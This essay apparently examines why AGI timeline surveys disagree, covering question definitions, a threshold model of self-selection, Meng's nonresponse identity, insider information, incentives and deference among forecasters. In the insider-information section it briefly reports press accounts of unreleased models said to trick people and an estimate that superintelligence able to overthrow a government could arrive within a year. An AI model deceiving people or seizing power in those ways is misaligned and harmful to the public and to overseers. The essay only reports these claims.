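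The forum post's title is fair as a complaint about what people had been told, but 2073 is a compromise between two contradictory sets of answers, not a better measurement of what researchers believe. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence in his use of the median. His advice to report a range is easier to accept, because the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048, and no single date conveys that. Part of this spread comes from respondents answering different versions of the question. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

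### The Summit question beside HLMI and LEAP

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, adds a third definition and a condition.

| | Summit | HLMI | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much work | Over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | Every task | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Physical work | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
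| Quality | Better than human workers | Better than human workers | Better than a 90th-percentile professional |
| Cost | Below human labour | Below human labour | Up to five times human labour |
| What must have happened | Machines could be built | Machines could be built | The system is on sale and most panellists agree that it is AGI |
| Assumption | None stated | No major disruption to science | AGI arrives before 2100 |

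The Summit question is easier than HLMI in one respect, because machines can fail at nearly a tenth of roles and still qualify. But it asks about jobs, and *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* explains "fully automatable" in almost exactly the words AI Impacts used for full automation of labour. Its wording is therefore closest to that of the question that produced 2098. The 90% threshold, however, excludes the jobs that AI Impacts had just asked its respondents to picture. AI researchers might answer the Summit question with a date before 2042 or one well after it.

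One reader of the Summit results thought that replacing "all" with "90%" had cut the disagreement over 50% dates about tenfold. Another replied that most of the difference came from surveying different people. We can't tell from the results who is right, because both the wording and the people differed between the surveys. Finding out would require asking the researchers AI Impacts surveyed the Summit question, or asking the safety leaders the HLMI question.

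Physical work is easier to adjust for. Several Summit respondents said including it had pushed their dates later. One put the effect at one to three years and expected robots to be the limiting factor. Another noted that more than a tenth of today's roles, such as building, cutting hair and serving food, are manual or need a human-like body. If that one-to-three-year estimate holds for the group, the Summit date for computer work alone would be about 2030 to 2032, which is the figure to compare with LEAP's.

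LEAP's date needs an adjustment in the other direction, because it is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. The overall chance by any year is 80% of the conditional chance, so it reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the adjusted date is about halfway between the experts' 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065, or around 2057. This is approximate, because the published figures are medians that may come from different people.

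After both adjustments, the gap between the safety leaders and the LEAP experts grows from 17 years to at least 25. Other parts of LEAP's definition would narrow it again, because a top professional is harder to beat than an ordinary worker and a panel may take years to agree that AGI exists. But these terms could explain the whole gap only if the experts expected a very long wait between AI that could do 90% of jobs and AI that most of them would call AGI. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's article also gives a different standard from the main text, describing AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

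### What a loose definition does

In an October 2026 poll from the publication Cybernews, 22.3% of researchers said that AGI already exists. The poll's definition of AGI required the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones the system wasn't originally trained for, but it didn't specify how wide that range had to be or set a limit on cost. Two respondents with the same opinion of today's models could therefore give different answers, one saying "already" and the other "in five years".

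According to Playtech, another 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. That brings the total to 46.6% within two years and 66% within five, so the median answer falls somewhere around 2029 to 2031. This sample of researchers from many parts of the field expects AGI sooner than the safety leaders do, but the two groups were using different definitions of AGI, so the comparison doesn't show that safety leaders are more sceptical.

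The same poll also shows how much a stricter standard changes the answers. When asked about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts across many fields, only 5.9% of respondents said it already exists.

### A checklist for comparing two medians

A reader comparing two medians can use the questions below to check how the surveys differ. If they differ on a point and the difference can't reasonably be converted into years, subtracting one median from the other won't measure how far the two groups disagree.

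1. Do both definitions cover the same share of work, and do both include physical work?
2. Must the system be possible to build, on sale or in wide use, and at what cost?
3. Does either date assume something, such as arrival before 2100? If the survey also gives the probability of that assumption, convert the date as above.
4. Did both groups supply a year for a set probability, a probability for a set year, or a best guess?
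5. Is each published figure the median of people's own dates, or a year read off a combined curve?
6. How many months apart did the surveyors ask?

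## Estimating how far selection moves the answer

Safety leaders and other researchers would probably give different dates even if they were asked identical questions, partly because of who becomes a safety leader. Nobody has measured how strongly an early timeline draws people into AI safety, but a simple model can show how strong that effect would have to be to produce the dates in the surveys.

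### A threshold model of joining

A simple model of selection starts with everyone who knows enough about AI to have a timeline and could have gone into AI safety. Each has an inclination to join that depends on worry, curiosity, friends in the field, pay and much else. Those whose inclination passes a threshold join.

The model uses the logarithm of each timeline, measured in years from now, because timelines bunch together near the present and trail off into the far future. On a log scale, the step from 5 years to 10 is as long as the step from 20 to 40. If the logs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the result depends on three numbers: the standard deviation of the logs, s, which measures how much people disagree; the correlation, r, between a strong inclination to join and a short timeline; and the share of people who join, p.

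The average log among joiners is then lower than the average among everyone by

r × s × λ

where λ (lambda) is how far the average joiner's inclination lies above the general average, in standard deviations. It equals the height of the bell curve at the threshold divided by p. The formula makes sense because each extra standard deviation of inclination goes, on average, with a log timeline that is shorter by r × s, and joiners have λ of them.

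Suppose that 1% of people join. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above average, the height of the curve there is 0.0267, and λ is 2.67. Let s be 1.1 and the typical timeline be 16 years, the time from February 2026, when the safety leaders answered, to the researchers' HLMI date of 2042. The typical joiner's timeline is then about 12 years if r is 0.1 and about 7 years if r is 0.3. The safety leaders' median answer was 2033, which was 7 years away, so a correlation of about 0.28 could produce the whole gap between them and the researchers.

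That is a weak correlation. Under it, someone who expects AGI in about 5 years has a 1.7% chance of joining, and someone who expects it in 48 years has a 0.3% chance. Yet the people who join give dates nine years earlier than the population they came from, without anyone in the model being dishonest or careless.

The calculation shows that selection could explain the gap, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. If safety leaders know more than other researchers, r could be zero and the gap would look the same.

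A value of 1.1 for s is reasonable for a broad group of experts, judging by a survey from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs. In each group a few people gave very distant years, which made the mean number of years 1.6 to 2.3 times the median. If the logs of the individual answers, in years from the survey, follow a bell curve, those ratios correspond to values of s from about 1.0 to 1.3. People may disagree more or less today than they did then.

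The correlation needed to produce the whole gap changes with both assumptions:

| | 10% join | 1% join | 0.1% join |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| s = 1.1 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| s = 1.4 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Nobody knows p, because nobody can say who "could have gone into AI safety", but even a tenfold cut in p, from 1% to 0.1%, raises λ only from 2.67 to 3.37. Disagreement about dates matters more, because selection can favour early dates only if people differ about them. In the top left corner of the table, r would have to be 0.59, which is high for one belief among the many things that shape a career.

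### What selection does to the spread

The model makes a second prediction, about how much the joiners disagree with each other. A weak correlation moves the typical answer a long way but hardly narrows the range of answers. The standard deviation among joiners is

s × √(1 − r² × λ × (λ − c))

where c is the threshold, 2.33 when 1% join. At r = 0.3, the square root comes to 0.96, so the joiners' standard deviation is only about 4% smaller than everyone's. Most of what makes one person's timeline differ from another's has nothing to do with joining, and those differences remain among the people who join.

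The summit's results don't fit this prediction. If selection alone had moved the typical timeline from 16 years to 7, the middle half of the safety leaders' dates should have run from about 2029 to 2040. It ran from 2031 to 2036, which is 5 to 10 years away. That range implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 on the log scale, half what the model predicts.

Stronger selection could narrow the range enough, but it would make the median too early. If s is 1.1, r would have to be about 0.93, and the typical safety leader would then expect AGI within about a year. Selection alone could match both the median and the range only if r were about 0.5 and s were about 0.6, which would mean the wider group disagreed much less than the experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed. Both values are possible, but needing both makes selection a much less plausible explanation than it seems from the figure of 0.28.

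Self-selection on timelines wouldn't normally produce a tight cluster of dates, so something else has probably narrowed the range. The safety leaders may have taken their dates from the same few sources or reached similar conclusions from the same evidence. Many people also like to answer with round years such as 2030 and 2035. Selection could still be a cause of the early median, but a reader who sees a tight cluster of insider dates should look for a second cause.

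### The cost of a small correlation

The threshold model deals with who joins the field. For the later question of who answers a survey, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact identity in 2018. It applies to any list of people, some of whom reply:

error = correlation of replying with the answer × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of the answers

The error is the average answer among those who reply minus the average for the whole list, and f is the fraction who reply. The error equals the covariance between replying and the answer, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Since a person either replies or doesn't, the standard deviation of replying is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by f gives the square root in the formula. The identity doesn't require the answers to follow a bell curve.

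The formula includes the fraction of people who reply, but not the number of replies. If a surveyor picks people at random and all of them answer, the correlation between replying and the answer a person would give differs from zero only by chance, and it is tiny when the list is long. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, the correlation can be much larger, and thousands of replies may not help much if they are a small fraction of the list.

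In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, so f is 10.3% and the square root is 2.95. If the correlation between replying and expecting HLMI early were 0.05, then in a list split evenly between people who expect it early and people who expect it late, 11.8% of the first group and 8.8% of the second would reply. Few surveyors would notice that difference, but it would shift the average by 0.15 standard deviations, which is the typical error of a random sample of about 46 people.

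With s at 1.1, an error of 0.15 standard deviations changes a timeline by only about 18%. The researchers' date was 18 years away when they answered, so the distortion would be about three years. That is a third of the gap between the researchers and the safety leaders, and far smaller than the 56-year gap between the researchers' answers to two similar questions.

The real correlation is unknown, because calculating it would require nonrespondents' answers. If it were 0.01, the replies would be as informative as about 1,150 random ones, and selection bias would not be a serious concern.

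The usual test case comes from 2021, when US surveys with huge numbers of replies overstated how many adults had received a Covid-19 vaccine. A far smaller but more carefully recruited panel came closer. Statisticians could calculate the correlation because official records of doses showed the true figure, but no such record exists for AGI.

The identity also implies that, if the correlation stays the same, the error grows as the response rate falls. AI Impacts' response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, which would make the error about a quarter larger in 2024 than in 2023. At a correlation of 0.05, that adds roughly half a year, so the falling response rate can't explain why the HLMI date moved five years earlier between those two surveys.

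### How AI Impacts checked its respondents

Surveyors can't measure the correlation directly, but they can try to keep it small and look for signs that it is large. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote individually to every author it could reach at the six venues, announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid participants. Payment helps because it brings in people with no special interest in the subject.

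Grace and colleagues report that 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey, compared with 73% in 2022. The question people skipped most often was about a timeline, the number of years until machines could do an AI researcher's job, but 90% still answered it. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

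AI Impacts could calculate a worst case for people who left the survey early or skipped the question. Even if all of them had been among the least worried, the median estimate of extinction risk would still have been 5%. The same method doesn't help with the people who never replied, because they were 85% of the list and their answers could have put the median anywhere.

The team therefore looked for indirect evidence. Invitations with different logos and affiliations drew similar response rates, so few people seem to have replied because they recognised the organisation. The team also looked up demographic details for many nonrespondents. Women replied at about 66% of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But they made up only about a tenth of the list, so even if their predicted dates differed from men's by ten years, their lower response would move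 the average date by about four months.

The strongest check is about extinction risk rather than timelines. Among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median extinction risk was 5%, the same as among all respondents. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise an alarm. For timelines, the more relevant figure is that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. If these people were three times as likely to reply as others and gave dates ten years earlier, a representative sample would have given an average date about half a year later.

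AI Impacts knows of a few people who refused to respond because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that opinion might explain about 10% of nonresponse, though AI Impacts doubts the share is that high. If it were, these refusers would have been 8.5% of the 2023 list. Even if all of them had answered "never", the median timeline would have risen only from 24 years to about 27, so AI Impacts has good grounds for its view that this group matters little.

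The 2024 survey team worried mainly about who was missing from its list, and it thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were underrepresented. If they should have been 10% of the sample but were only 3%, and they expect HLMI ten years sooner than everyone else, the published date is less than a year too late. With the same ten-year gap, the date would be five years too late only if the survey had missed half the field. Portfolio adds that the answers were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, which is probably a bigger problem for anyone using the date today.

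On these assumptions, most of the distortions that AI Impacts can see move the date by less than a year. The people who refused could move it by about three years, but only if all of them would have said "never". The distortions don't all move the date in the same direction. People may also have stayed silent for reasons that are related to their timelines but don't show up in their demographics, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

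### Asking the people who refused

Müller and Bostrom tried to estimate the effect of selection by inviting four groups to their survey. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is an easier standard than AI Impacts' definition of HLMI.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
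| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | About 250 | 26 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 |

The group with the earliest date also had the highest response rate. People from the AGI conferences were 20% of those invited and 42% of those who replied. Their median was 2040 and every other group's was 2048 or later, but the median for all respondents was also 2040. The combined date therefore mostly reflects the opinion of people who had travelled to a conference because they wanted AI research to return to general intelligence. They also knew the surveyors, who had hosted the event.

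Müller and Bostrom worried that people who find the idea confused would be less likely to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, had written back to call the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Most of the people invited had not replied. To learn what they thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer.

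Three nonrespondents then answered. For the two from the most-cited authors group, the average 50% date for machine intelligence was 25 years before the group's median. The one from the philosophy conference gave a date at least 35 years after that group's median, though still before its mean, which a few very distant answers had pulled up. Müller and Bostrom concluded that these answers didn't support the worry that nonrespondents expect later dates, but that the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

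The second half of that conclusion deserves more weight than the first. Twenty-five of the 28 still did not respond when pressed, and they are the people whose views the exercise was meant to uncover. Someone who gives in to a polite email probably didn't feel strongly about refusing. Dreyfus objected to the question itself, so more reminders would not have got a date from him. The averages also exclude the seven respondents who ticked "never" for the 50% date and the 28 who did so for the 90% date.

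Still, the idea was good, and later surveyors could improve on it by paying a random hundred nonrespondents well to answer one question, then comparing their dates with the original respondents'. That would give a rough estimate of the correlation in Meng's identity, which demographic checks can't provide.

### The two-decade gap

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* is an older attempt to put an upper limit on the bias without contacting the people missing from the surveys. It starts from the same idea as the threshold model. People who are already optimistic about AI progress are more likely to enter the field, and those who think human-level AI is near are more likely to go on to work on AGI. Their predicted dates for human-level AI will then be earlier than those of randomly chosen people who became equally well informed.

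In a set of public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the median person working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers expected it sooner than other people did. AI Impacts reasoned that several things could lead AGI researchers to predict earlier dates, including selection, wishful thinking and underestimating how long projects take, while few would lead them to predict later ones. Selection therefore accounts for at most the whole gap of about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers.

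The next step in the argument is that most of the bias is in the AGI researchers' timelines, because they are the smaller group. The threshold model supports this. When 1% of people leave a pool because their timelines are short, the typical timeline of the other 99% starts at 16 years and lengthens by less than two months.

The weak point is the claim that nothing important offsets the selection bias. AI Impacts itself allows that expertise could move dates in either direction. If working on AGI teaches people how hard it is and moves their dates ten years later, a gap of twenty years would hide a selection bias of thirty, and the limit would fail. The limit holds only if knowledge makes people's dates earlier or leaves them unchanged, which is part of what we wanted to find out.

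The collection is also small, with only 13 statements by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers since 2000. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the comparable gap, between attendees of the AGI conferences and the most-cited authors, was ten years rather than twenty. Both groups in the comparison chose to work on AI, so the gap between them doesn't measure any bias they share.

Even a sound limit of two decades would be of little use now, because the whole gap between the safety leaders and AI Impacts' researchers is nine years. The limit dates from a time when typical forecasts were several decades away and left room for an error of that size. Sarma and colleagues still repeat the general warning that selection may give optimistic researchers too much weight in expert surveys, citing an undated AI Impacts page.

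### A larger survey with a different picture

Critics of AI Impacts often argue that its results depend on who runs the survey and what it asks. Scientific American made that complaint in the headline *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* after the 2023 results appeared. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports an alternative survey by a University College London team, which covered 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and which the team believes is the largest of its kind.

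The survey asked researchers for their biggest worry about AI, not their timelines, and only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs all ranked higher. The team concludes that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. AI Impacts' respondents seem to be a different group, since about half gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance.

But the two results can both be true. Portfolio points out that a person can think an extreme outcome has a real chance of happening and still worry more about something else. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since "alignment and control" (another 4%) and loss of human agency were separate categories.

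O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' approach more than to its sample. They note that the organisation running the survey focuses on existential risk. They also say that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. AI Impacts answers that these guesses are rough, but that every AI policy already rests on someone's guess about the future. On the concern that it might try to please its funders, it says that such surveys have been easy to fund and that, to reduce bias, it spends much of the money on paying respondents.

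In its reply to critics, AI Impacts criticizes the London survey's sample. It says the survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and did not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. It also says that the survey's population was chosen in an unclear way and that a fifth of the completed questionnaires were left out.

The team behind the 2026 paper drew 99,516 people at random from the author lists of 43,325 AI papers on the preprint site arXiv and emailed them, with two reminders and no payment. It excluded incomplete questionnaires and those from people who had not ticked a consent box. The paper's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3% of those invited. The team acknowledges that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

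AI Impacts has the better case on response. By Meng's identity, with the same assumed correlation of 0.05, the London survey's 4,260 replies are equivalent to about 18 random ones and AI Impacts' 2,052 to about 46, so the larger survey would be less accurate. But the correlations may differ, because a questionnaire about worries and responsibilities may attract different people from one about the pace of progress. The London survey also invited a wider range of people, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. That helps in learning what a typical user of AI methods thinks, but many of these people have no better basis than other educated readers for predicting when AGI will arrive.

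In the London survey, researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to name hype as their main worry, by 7% to 4%. Most of the company researchers presumably don't work at the leading AI companies, but the result is a reason not to assume that everyone in industry expects AGI sooner than academics do.

The other finding comes closest to measuring r. The team asked researchers whether AGI is inevitable, without defining AGI, and 51% agreed while 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). If we treat that worry as a proxy for joining AI safety, and belief that AGI is inevitable as a proxy for a short timeline, the threshold model gives a correlation of roughly 0.3. The 5% and 1% figures are small and rounded, so the true correlation could easily be 0.2 or 0.4.

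r itself is probably lower, because not everyone who worries about AI makes a career of it. Suppose that worry and joining correlate at 0.5, and that timelines affect joining only through worry. Then r would be about 0.15, and a typical timeline of 16 years would become about 10 among those who join. In that case, selection would account for about six years of the nine-year gap between the researchers' timelines and the safety leaders'.

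## Separating knowledge, motive and imitation

If selection accounts for about six of the nine years between the safety leaders' date and the AI researchers' date, other factors must explain the remaining three years, and why the leaders' dates are closer together than selection alone would make them. Insiders may have private information, gain from giving certain dates, share habits of judgement that distort forecasts, or copy one another. Private information is a good reason for an outsider to move towards the insiders' dates, but the other explanations are mostly reasons to discount those dates.

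### What insiders know, and for how long

In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck tried to put a number on private information by comparing a hypothetical job at a leading AI company with staying outside and having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know n months from now. Buck, a safety researcher who talks to company staff all the time, thinks the two would be about equally useful to him if n were 2.5. The company staff he asked gave a similar median.

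Insiders' lead over the public used to be longer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model, and it kept o1, an early model trained to reason step by step, secret for ten months. Anthropic published test results for its model Mythos one month after its staff began using it, although it held back the model itself. Buck thinks companies now wait less mainly because of competition. He also points out that employees learn only some of their own company's secrets and have to wait to learn those of other companies.

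Someone with a 2.5-month lead should, on average, already give the date that well-informed outsiders will give 2.5 months from now. Metaculus users moved their date 31 months earlier between October 2025 and October 2026. At that pace, a 2.5-month lead would make someone's date about half a year earlier than outsiders' dates, and even a ten-month lead like the one OpenAI had with o1 would make it only a little over two years earlier. The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys moved their date five years earlier in about fourteen months. At that pace, a 2.5-month lead would make a difference of just under a year. Both estimates are probably high because they come from periods when dates were moving earlier quickly.

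Private information of this kind therefore explains perhaps a year of the nine-year gap. Broader knowledge could explain more. Buck hears a lot of industry gossip, and an academic who mostly reads published papers may be a year behind him. At the same two rates, a year's delay would account for roughly two and a half to four years of difference in timelines. But most of that delay would come from paying less attention to public facts, which an outsider can fix without private information.

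The lead may also be growing again. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the staff warnings behind the Novara Media headline about models that trick people. According to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that some of them may never reach the public, though OpenAI had released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a week earlier. Buck had expected something like this, because a company confident of its lead has less reason to release its best model.

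Even so, outsiders can learn from the news what a model does, without access to it, and take that into account in their timelines. For example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with help from a research version of Anthropic's Claude. Exame reports that the communities around the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified the proof.

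Private information matters most for claims about the next year or so. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed development (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen, and outsiders can't tell whether anything he had seen as a director influenced his estimate. If it did, the estimate deserves more weight than the same one from a campaigner. An internal test result is much weaker evidence about progress by 2040, which depends on chip supply, investment, law and whether today's methods stall.

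Secrets can also point to later dates. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders did that training AI agents by trial and error on long tasks, at ever larger scale, would not be enough for massive gains in ability. He would have liked to know this sooner, and it would have been a reason for the staff to give later dates than everyone else.

One commenter on Buck's post added that people inside a company work on an idea for years before the company knows whether it will succeed, though the commenter made no strong claim about how much this matters. Knowing about these ideas could help with longer forecasts, but many of them fail, so it is less useful than knowing a result.

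Among the four groups of insiders, chief executives gain the most from private information and campaigners the least. Comparing companies is one way to check how much this information influences forecasts. If it determined them, staff at companies with different private information should often disagree, and a forecast shared across companies would need another explanation, such as public evidence or copying.

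### Reasons to sound early and reasons to sound moderate

Company insiders and safety advocates both have incentives to predict early dates for AGI. An executive who tells investors that AGI is two years away gives them a reason to pay for the next data centre, and employees who own shares benefit too. Urgency also brings campaigners and safety organisations donations, recruits and press coverage.

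People also have incentives not to state short timelines. A chief executive who announces that dangerous AI is a year away invites regulation and questions about why the company is still building it. A campaigner who names 2027 will be easy to mock if the prediction fails. Researchers may not want to look strange.

One safety researcher described this last pressure in an online discussion of risk surveys. In August 2020 he felt uneasy about giving his real probabilities in a survey because he worried that they would make him or his community seem weird. He was about to answer 65% where he expected a number of reputable colleagues to say 10%. He gave his real figures, in what he believed was an anonymous survey. But after talking to two people who he thought would find high numbers off-putting, he noticed that he had unintentionally given them unusually low odds of transformative AI within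 ten years.

If many researchers do this, their public timelines are later than their private ones. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the effect was large. If people hold back in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates of risk than public statements do. Yet three earlier anonymous surveys all produced notably lower estimates than the one under discussion. Both accounts can be true, because the surveys reached different mixes of people.

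Company staff sometimes raise the problem themselves, as Mary Phuong did when she warned about her pay in her Palisade interview. Her warning is honest, but it doesn't tell a listener which way to correct. Her salary might lead her to exaggerate how powerful the company's models are or to play down how dangerous they are. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* raises the first possibility, noting that companies effectively advertise their product when they warn that it is powerful enough to destroy the world.

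There is little evidence that insiders' warnings are only advertising. Jacob Coxon, who no longer worked for Anthropic, called his former colleagues' fears "completely genuine" in an interview excerpt published by Grabien. Investors don't clearly reward such warnings either. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price for the first time on the morning Axios published its report. A single morning's trading could have many causes, but the fall is weak evidence against the theory that alarm raises the share price.

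Sincerity doesn't remove the bias. Someone whose savings depend on AGI arriving soon has a reason to find the arguments for it convincing, and may come to sincerely believe them. Anonymous surveys don't correct this bias, because they only make it easier for people to say what they believe.

It is also hard to estimate how many years incentives add to or subtract from a forecast. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all run companies that benefit from excitement about AI, yet in 2025 their dates ranged from 2026 to as late as 2035, so other influences evidently matter a lot too. Incentives probably matter most for chief executives speaking in public, then for campaigners and for staff who own shares. They should matter less in an anonymous survey such as the summit's, although its respondents lead organisations whose donors may read the results.

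### Why early dates get published

People also choose whether to announce a date. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that early dates reach the public more often than late ones, even if everyone is honest. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years will usually be more concerned about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and so will talk about it more. Publishers also prefer more worrying books. A preference for surprising claims has a less clear effect, because it favours both very early and very late dates.

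Record-keeping can add to the problem. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. One collection of AI forecasts includes Kurzweil's prediction but omits Kapor's, because "not by 2029" doesn't give a date.

AI Impacts gives an example in which nobody makes such a mistake. Ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 mention it, because the others have no reason to. The median date is 2050 across all ten authors, but it falls in the 2020s among the five who mention AI. A reader who collected forecasts from these books would get a median about 25 years too early.

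The real effect seems to be smaller. AI Impacts very roughly estimated that the median date in public statements was less than a decade earlier than in surveys. It expects surveys to show less of this bias because people usually decide whether to take part before they see the questions, and answering takes little effort. The estimate assumes that people who make public statements otherwise resemble survey respondents, which is doubtful.

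Publication bias therefore matters most for executives, campaigners and staff who speak out, whose timelines usually reach readers through interviews and posts. A collection of public quotes from these groups needs a larger correction than a survey of the same people.

### The inside view and the view from close up

When people estimate how long a project will take, they tend to imagine the steps needed to finish it and forget how often something goes wrong. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the resulting optimism the planning fallacy. Kahneman later called this way of forecasting the inside view and contrasted it with the outside view, which starts from how long similar projects took.

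Daniel Kahneman saw the planning fallacy first-hand in a team writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. The members guessed that they would finish in about two years. One of them, a curriculum expert, had made the same guess moments before he recalled that roughly 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. The team took eight years. The expert knew the relevant facts but didn't use them until someone asked, so expertise alone is not much protection against the fallacy.

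Katja Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, found a possible case of the same error among AI researchers. In surveys at the time, researchers expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years. But when the economist Robin Hanson asked researchers how far their own subfields had come, most estimated that the past twenty years had covered only 5 or 10% of the distance to human-level ability, with little sign of acceleration. At that speed, the rest would take about two to four centuries. The estimates may differ because researchers take the inside view when asked for a date and the outside view when asked about past progress.

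Grace also listed other explanations. Hanson had asked only a few people, in conversation, and their answers agreed with his own opinion. Researchers may have had good reasons to expect acceleration, or may have thought that a few fast-moving subfields would be enough. Perhaps nobody can answer either question.

Later data weaken the case for the planning fallacy. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the direct forecast of HLMI was slightly later than the one extrapolated from past progress (24 years versus 19), so the discrepancy Grace noticed had disappeared. The forecasts could still be too optimistic, because researchers may also overestimate how far their field has come.

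Working close to a technology can make people more cautious instead. An engineer sees the failed training runs and the demonstrations that work only on the third attempt, while outsiders mostly see the successes. This may be why researchers at companies were more likely than academics to name hype as their main worry in the London survey. Thinking about obstacles may also partly explain why AI Impacts' respondents predicted full automation so much later than HLMI, as they had just named a job they expected to be among the last automated.

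So the same engineer may underestimate the work that remains on a familiar project and still be more sceptical than an outsider who has seen only the demonstration. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on the question. A surveyor could find out by asking a random half of company staff to list obstacles before they give a date. If their dates were much later than the other half's, it would mean that staff usually leave out problems they already know about.

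The planning fallacy should matter most for technical staff and the executives who rely on their schedules, because they are forecasting their own project, while safety researchers are mostly forecasting other people's. Volunteers aren't building AGI, but they can pick up the same error by repeating a company's date.

### When many dates come from a few people

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022), Sam Clarke complained that few people who report a timeline have worked one out themselves. He worried that people were treating each other's dates as independent opinions when all of them came from the same ten or so people. They would then become overconfident, because each repetition would look like new evidence.

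Clarke also advertised a survey, which 91 readers of the online forums Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered. Each named the three people or sources they deferred to most on timelines. Two answers came up at least twice as often as any other: the respondent's own judgement, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for an influential model of AI timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky followed. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third hardly changed the results.

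The results support a mild version of Clarke's worry. Many respondents at least claimed to think for themselves, and they named a wider range of people than one organiser had expected. But the organisers considered the views of Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky similar enough to group together, and some of the people named less often probably deferred to those named more often. Respondents may also have exaggerated their independence, since people on these forums admire it. One reader of the results admitted that her own view was heavily influenced by hearing that Cotra had said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo five to seven years.

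People can copy someone else's timeline while believing that arguments persuaded them. A commenter on Clarke's post described hearing that AI is a certain number of years away for technical reasons. The listener believes that the reasons were convincing, but was persuaded mostly by the speaker's confidence. The listener also rarely hears the arguments that the speaker left out.

Copied opinions can still be right. Another commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach some new level of ability, and that they had heard this from smart people they trusted. He asked a couple of those people and traced the prediction to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. It came true about a year later. The prediction was valuable, but it was one person's judgement, and counting it a dozen times would have been a mistake.

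Forum readers try to avoid this by separating two kinds of belief. An independent impression is what a person concludes from the evidence and arguments, including arguments heard from others. An all-things-considered view also takes into account what other people believe and how reliable they seem. Someone acting on one person's answer should want the all-things-considered view, while someone averaging many answers should want independent impressions, because the averaging already takes other people's opinions into account.

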